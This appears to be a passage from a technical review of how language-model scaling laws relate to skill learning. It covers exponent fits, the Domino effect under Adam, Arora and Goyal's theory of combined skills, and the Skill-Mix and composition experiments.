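Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted two newer collections of training runs, 404 from an earlier project called Farseer and 134 of their own. They used the Chinchilla formula and a coupled formula that raises the sum of its parameter and data terms to a further power. Like Xu and colleagues, they found that parameters and data interact, and the coupled formula usually predicted losses more accurately. They also repeated the fits using only runs with small models or small datasets. For the coupled formula, the exponents below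 apply when the other resource is unlimited, which is the case the theory describes.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla study, original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Same, cheaper runs only | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
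| Same, all runs, coupled formula | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Same, cheaper runs only | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Same, all runs, coupled formula | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The data exponent is above the prediction in every row but one. The coupled formula comes close to the prediction on one collection, but on the other it gives a data exponent larger than the parameter exponent, which the theory rules out. These fits can't settle whether the prediction holds, because the exponents change with the formula and the choice of runs. On the Farseer runs, the coupled formula also puts the unavoidable loss near zero, a value that Videau and colleagues don't take literally. Still, the predicted relation has little support from language models so far.

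A different data exponent wouldn't by itself rule out learning by separate skills. The relation x/(1 + x) assumes that a skill's frequency determines both its share of the loss and how fast it is learned. In the network that Ren and colleagues studied, a component's share of the loss is proportional to the square of its strength, while the time needed to learn it is inversely proportional to the strength. A parameter exponent of x then implies a time exponent of 2x/(1 + x), which is larger than x whenever x is below 1.

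### The Domino effect

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, propose that the choice of optimizer explains the high data exponents. Nam and colleagues used plain gradient descent for their time experiments, but language models usually train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with Adam on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began to make rapid progress on it just after it had finished learning the more common one. They call this the Domino effect.

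Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, shows how this can happen. It moves every parameter by the same amount, and the gradient determines only the direction. If two skills share parameters, the common skill has the larger gradient and sets the direction for almost every parameter. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient vanishes and the rarer skill sets the directions. The steps are as large as before, so the second skill takes no longer to learn than the first.

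In the extreme case, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino model, every skill takes the same time to learn, so learning n skills takes time proportional to n. Since the excess loss is proportional to n^(−α), the time exponent is α, the same as the parameter exponent. Under plain gradient descent, learning n skills takes time proportional to n^(α+1), so the time exponent is α/(α+1). For α = 0.6, the time exponent is 0.375 under plain gradient descent and 0.6 in the Domino model.

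The Domino model assumes that each skill is far more common than the next, which isn't true of a Zipf distribution. With α = 0.6, the hundredth skill is only 1.6 per cent more common than the next. Liu and colleagues found that the effect was clear only for steep distributions and the first few skills. But here too, the exponent doesn't depend on skills being learned strictly one after another. In their more general Resource model, the speed at which a skill improves is its gradient divided by the sum of all skills' gradients and a constant for wasted effort. Without waste, learning speeds up as the total gradient shrinks. After n skills the total is proportional to n^(−α), so learning runs n^α times as fast as under gradient descent, which cancels the extra time rarer skills need. With waste, the speed-up ends once the total falls below the constant, and the time exponent returns to α/(α+1).

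Exponents between the two predictions would therefore be unsurprising. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 sparse parity tasks and mostly found such exponents with the better-performing settings of Adam, though the values changed with the settings. Michaud and colleagues, also using Adam, measured a time exponent of 0.45 at α = 0.4, which is above the larger of the two predictions, the Domino model's 0.4.

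Liu and colleagues cite the nearly equal exponents in the corrected Chinchilla fit in support of the Domino model for language models, though they don't claim that it fully describes scaling. Equal exponents are weak evidence for the model, because the smooth-approximation account of Bahri and colleagues also predicts them. Liu and colleagues also simulated a model with fewer parameters than its 1,000 skills, so that the skills had to overlap. At α = 0, they measured a parameter exponent of about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's, whereas the quantization and Domino models both predict zero. The match could be a coincidence, since the simulation had a fixed number of skills and its loss dropped sharply once there were about 600 parameters.

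The advantage of sign descent also depends on whether skills share parameters. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that predicts each token from the one before it and has separate parameters for each preceding token. For α above zero, gradient descent has the time exponent α/(α+1), as in the model of Nam and colleagues, and sign descent scales worse. Sign descent has a large advantage only at α = 0, the classic form of Zipf's law, where the number of steps it needs grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. Gradient descent needs a number of steps almost proportional to the vocabulary size. In a small example with four skills, Liu and colleagues found that sign descent learned all four at the same pace when each skill had its own parameter, and that the Domino effect appeared only when the skills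 shared parameters.

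## Arora and Goyal on competence at combined skills

The theories described so far start from separate skills and derive the shape of the loss curve. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, instead take scaling laws as given and work out what a falling loss implies about a model's skills. They therefore don't need to explain how training works. They conclude that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills, even though most combinations never appear in the training data.

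### The skill graph

The theory divides text into text-pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Comprehending a text-piece takes k skills. An unknown process draws these skills independently from a large pool and turns them into text. Arora and Goyal represent this as a graph with skills on one side and text-pieces on the other, linking each text-piece to the skills it needs. They don't have to list the skills or define what it means to combine them.

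Arora and Goyal measure comprehension with multiple-choice questions added at test time. The standard example is a sentence from Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" could grammatically mean either group, but any reader who knows about permits and demonstrations will say that the councilmen feared violence. A model that gives the two answers equal probability has a loss of one bit, all of it excess loss because a person has no doubt about the answer. The same uncertainty would probably worsen the model's predictions of nearby words. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that the average loss on such questions tracks the excess loss on ordinary text to within about 10 per cent.

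Competence at a skill is the model's success rate on text-pieces that need it. A mistake counts against all k skills in the text-piece, even if the model failed at only one of them, so this measure understates what the model can do. A text-piece contains a mistake if the total loss on its questions is at least 0.5. If the average loss per text-piece is δ, the share of text-pieces with mistakes, θ, is therefore at most 2δ.

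### From average loss to individual skills

Suppose that θ = 0.1, so the average error rate is 10 per cent. Some skills may have higher error rates, because the mistakes may fall on any set of text-pieces and could cluster around certain skills. We can conclude only that at least 80 per cent of skills have error rates of at most 50 per cent. If more than a fifth of skills had error rates above 50 per cent, the average would exceed 10 per cent.

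Mistakes can't cluster so tightly when each text-piece needs many random skills, because a text-piece that involves one troublesome skill also involves k − 1 others. Arora and Goyal take a set containing a share θ of the text-pieces and a group containing a share q of the skills. They calculate the probability that, in a random graph, the group has at least r times its expected number of lines to the set. This probability shrinks exponentially with the number of text-pieces, while the number of possible sets grows exponentially at a rate equal to the entropy H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ). If the probability shrinks faster than the number of sets grows, almost certainly no such set exists, regardless of where the model makes its mistakes. The number of possible groups of skills is negligible by comparison, because the theory assumes far fewer skills than text-pieces.

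The condition for this is

H(θ) < kθ × KL(rq‖q),

where KL(rq‖q) = rq ln r + (1 − rq) ln((1 − rq)/(1 − q)) measures how far a share of rq departs from the expected share q. When the condition holds, at least a share 1 − q of skills have error rates of at most rθ.

For θ = 0.1, H(θ) is 0.325. With k = 8 and q = 0.2, KL must exceed 0.325/0.8 = 0.406, so r must be about 3.07. At least 80 per cent of skills then have error rates of at most about 31 per cent. With k = 16, this limit falls to about 24 per cent. With k = 2, the theorem gives no guarantee, because KL would have to exceed 1.63 but cannot be greater than 1.61. Arora and Goyal infer that models should learn skills better from complex text, which needs more skills per passage, than from simple text at the same loss.

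The counting argument is conservative. For any given fifth of the skills, the worst case is that all the mistakes fall on the text-pieces that need the most skills from that fifth. Calculating this case directly gives limits of about 23 per cent for k = 8 and 35 per cent for k = 2.

If some skills are more common than others, the theorem still holds, but it weights skills by frequency. The 80 per cent then refers to skills that account for 80 per cent of all uses, so a long tail of rare skills may remain unlearned.

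### Combinations the model has never seen

If scaling up halves the loss, θ falls from 0.1 to 0.05. We can then join the text-pieces at random into pairs, keeping all their questions. A joined piece contains a mistake if either half does, so at most 10 per cent of joined pieces contain mistakes. Each joined piece needs 2k random skills, or k random pairs of skills. If we treat each pair as a single skill, the theorem applies with the same k and the original θ of 0.1. At least 80 per cent of pairs therefore have error rates of at most 31 per cent, the same guarantee that single skills had before the loss halved. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to groups of four skills.

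Arora and Goyal rely on the original Chinchilla fit, in which tenfold increases in both parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss. Doubling the tuple size therefore takes about a hundred times as much compute. Tuple size grows as roughly the 0.15 power of compute, so competence at larger combinations emerges gradually.

Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills, in which a model is good at single skills after training on 10^10 tokens. Each tenfold increase in data, with parameters growing in step, doubles the number of skills the model can combine. At 10^13 tokens, the model should therefore be good at most combinations of eight skills. A general formula beside the example would require eight tenfold increases rather than three, but the proof supports the doubling rule. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 ways to choose eight skills out of 10,000. Even if every training token began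 a new text-piece with its own set of eight, the training data would include only about one in 250 trillion of these sets.

Arora and Goyal call this "slingshot generalization", because the model reaches levels of competence that the usual theory of generalization doesn't seem to allow. The result attracted attention in the dispute over whether language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper co-written by Emily Bender. Quanta Magazine's headline, "New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text", is a stronger claim than the theorem. If the theorem's premises hold, a model can't be relying on stored examples of each combination, but "understanding" here means only answering the questions correctly.

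### Do the premises hold?

Because the proof joins text-pieces, it is unclear whether the model combines skills or only uses them side by side. Two skills in a joined piece may come from unrelated passages, and no question covers both passages. A model can therefore satisfy the guarantee by handling each passage separately.

Joining isn't necessary for skills within the same text-piece. If 5 per cent of text-pieces contain mistakes, pairs of skills that occur in the same text-piece have an average error rate of 5 per cent, so at least 80 per cent of pairs have error rates of at most 25 per cent. The same reasoning covers 8-tuples if each text-piece needs at least eight skills. But the theory doesn't require any question to depend on several skills at once, so one question might test pronouns and the next arithmetic.

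In practice, even using skills side by side can cause errors. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected tasks that a model had solved in three out of three attempts and put several of them in one prompt. With ten science questions per prompt, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 fell by about seven percentage points. Across the models they tested, reasoning per task typically shrank as about the −0.54 power of the number of tasks, so each task in a group of ten received about 29 per cent as much reasoning as it would alone. Accuracy didn't fall on two sets of questions that need little reasoning, and these sets are closer to the theory's comprehension questions.

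The assumption that skills are drawn independently is a more serious problem for the argument about unseen combinations. The theorem allows for common and rare skills but not for skills that tend to occur together, as legal and financial knowledge do in a passage about a contract. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, state that complex combinations have a long-tailed, power-law distribution in training data. A model could then achieve a low loss mainly through familiar combinations, and that loss would be weak evidence of competence at the others. In their experiments, Llama-3-8B Instruct scored 36.3 on a test of complex instructions after training on examples generated from combinations chosen to fit together, and 30.8 when the combinations were random. They suggest that random mixing can produce incoherent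 instructions.

The assumption about questions has only partial support. Arora and Goyal prove a result for one artificial question, whether the next word is in one list or another. If the excess loss at that point is ε, the chance of a wrong answer is at most √(2ε). Halving ε lowers this limit by a factor of only 1.4, whereas the doubling rule requires the share of mistakes to halve as well. Some skills, such as irony, are also hard to test with multiple-choice questions because one of the options would explain the joke.

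Arora and Goyal limit the guarantee to text from the same distribution as the training data. The model may not learn many skills and combinations, and it may still sometimes fail at those it has learned. The theory can't predict how quickly the loss falls in particular fields such as mathematics or code, and Arora and Goyal leave writing and dialogue to future work. They note that skills could emerge faster than the theory guarantees, because it doesn't take into account how transformers work.

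### Skill-Mix

In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested how well language models combine skills in writing. They chose 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test they picked k skills and a topic at random and asked a model to illustrate all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Full marks also required the text to be on topic and make sense. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the best of three attempts counted. A stricter version left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill named in the text.

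| Share of combinations with full marks | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Larger models generally did better, as the theory predicts, but these scores don't test the doubling rule. The rule requires training data to grow with model size, and the three LLaMA-2 models share the same data. Scores also depend heavily on the grader. At k = 3, LLaMA-2 70B gave itself full marks on 47 per cent of combinations, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 2 per cent.

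Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successes involved new combinations. Using a public collection of web text as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, they calculated that at most about 7 per cent of the strict version's combinations of five skills and a topic would appear there. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 per cent, so over a third of its successes must have involved new combinations. For six skills the figures were 0.1 per cent and 8 per cent. The gap for five skills would disappear if GPT-4's training set were even twice as large as the stand-in, but the result for six could withstand a much larger error. Both calculations assume that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs.

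### Learning to combine skills from examples

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra training could teach small models to combine skills. They used GPT-4 to write 13,957 short texts, each illustrating one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, while the main test used skills from other categories, such as logic and theory of mind. When combining three of these held-out skills, LLaMA-2 13B improved from 4 to 37 per cent and Mistral 7B from 8 to 49 per cent. On four skills, more than any training text contained, Mistral improved from 1 to 26 per cent.

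Training on single skills alone was much less effective. It raised LLaMA-2's success with one literary or rhetorical skill from 52 to 87 per cent, but its success with two fell from 17 to 15 per cent. Mistral improved on pairs, from 18 to 43 per cent. Zhao and colleagues note that the theory doesn't cover gains in combining more skills than the training texts do. The experiment shows that the ability to combine skills depends on the training examples as well as on scale.

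Later studies used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and most found the same difference between single and combined skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often solved more than 69 per cent of problems that needed one of them, but mostly failed on problems that needed both. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained models to modify data structures, for example by inserting a number into a list. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences, but training on sequences improved both. Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes twenty steps correctly only 36 per cent of the time.

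A few combined examples may be enough to start the process. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended the ability to chain calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if earlier training included two-part examples. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on three-part problems from 58 to 78 per cent.

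None of this contradicts Arora and Goyal, whose training text already mixes skills, but it suggests that a model can't be expected to combine skills just because it has mastered each one. Difficulty also depends on more than the number of skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to build arithmetic expressions that equal a target number. The models learned to produce expressions of shapes they hadn't seen, but they mastered balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), which Arora co-wrote, introduces a measure of how hard it is for models to switch from one particular skill to another.

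### Thresholds and plateaus

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, extend the skill graph to explain abrupt emergence. In their model, a network learns small units called concepts from text and builds skills from them. Advanced skills also require simpler skills. Two skills become linked once they occur together often enough in the training data. The network can combine any two skills connected by a chain of links, so if it can combine A with B and B with C, it can combine A with C.

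This creates a threshold at an average of one link per skill. A large random network has only small connected groups below that threshold, but a single giant group forms above it and grows quickly. The giant group contains about 31 per cent of skills at 1.2 links per skill and 80 per cent at two. A task that needs three skills succeeds if all three are in this group, so the probability of success rises from about 3 per cent at 1.2 links per skill to 51 per cent at two.

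More advanced skills have higher thresholds. Performance therefore improves smoothly on a task that draws on a broad range of skill levels. On a task that draws on a few separate clusters of levels, it improves, plateaus and then improves again. Nayak and Varshney illustrate this with invented mixtures of skill levels rather than measurements of real tasks. The threshold also depends on the assumption about chains, which the reinforcement learning studies give some reason to doubt.

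### Comparison with the quantization model

The quantization model assumes that each sample involves at most one skill, which Nayak and Varshney think may be very unrealistic. Arora and Goyal's theory requires many skills per text-piece, because its guarantee depends on mistakes spreading across skills. Their theory takes the scaling law as given, so it doesn't need skill frequencies to follow Zipf's law, but it also can't explain why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent.

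The theories also differ on whether a model can partly learn a skill. The quantization model treats each skill as either learned or not, whereas Arora and Goyal measure competence on a scale from 0 to 1. But competence on their scale could take intermediate values and rise gradually even if the model learned each skill suddenly. Suppose that each text-piece needs eight skills and 10 per cent of text-pieces contain mistakes, all caused by missing skills. The missing skills would account for only about 1.3 per cent of skill uses, yet every fully learned skill would have an error rate of about 9 per cent, because it sometimes shares a text-piece with a missing one.
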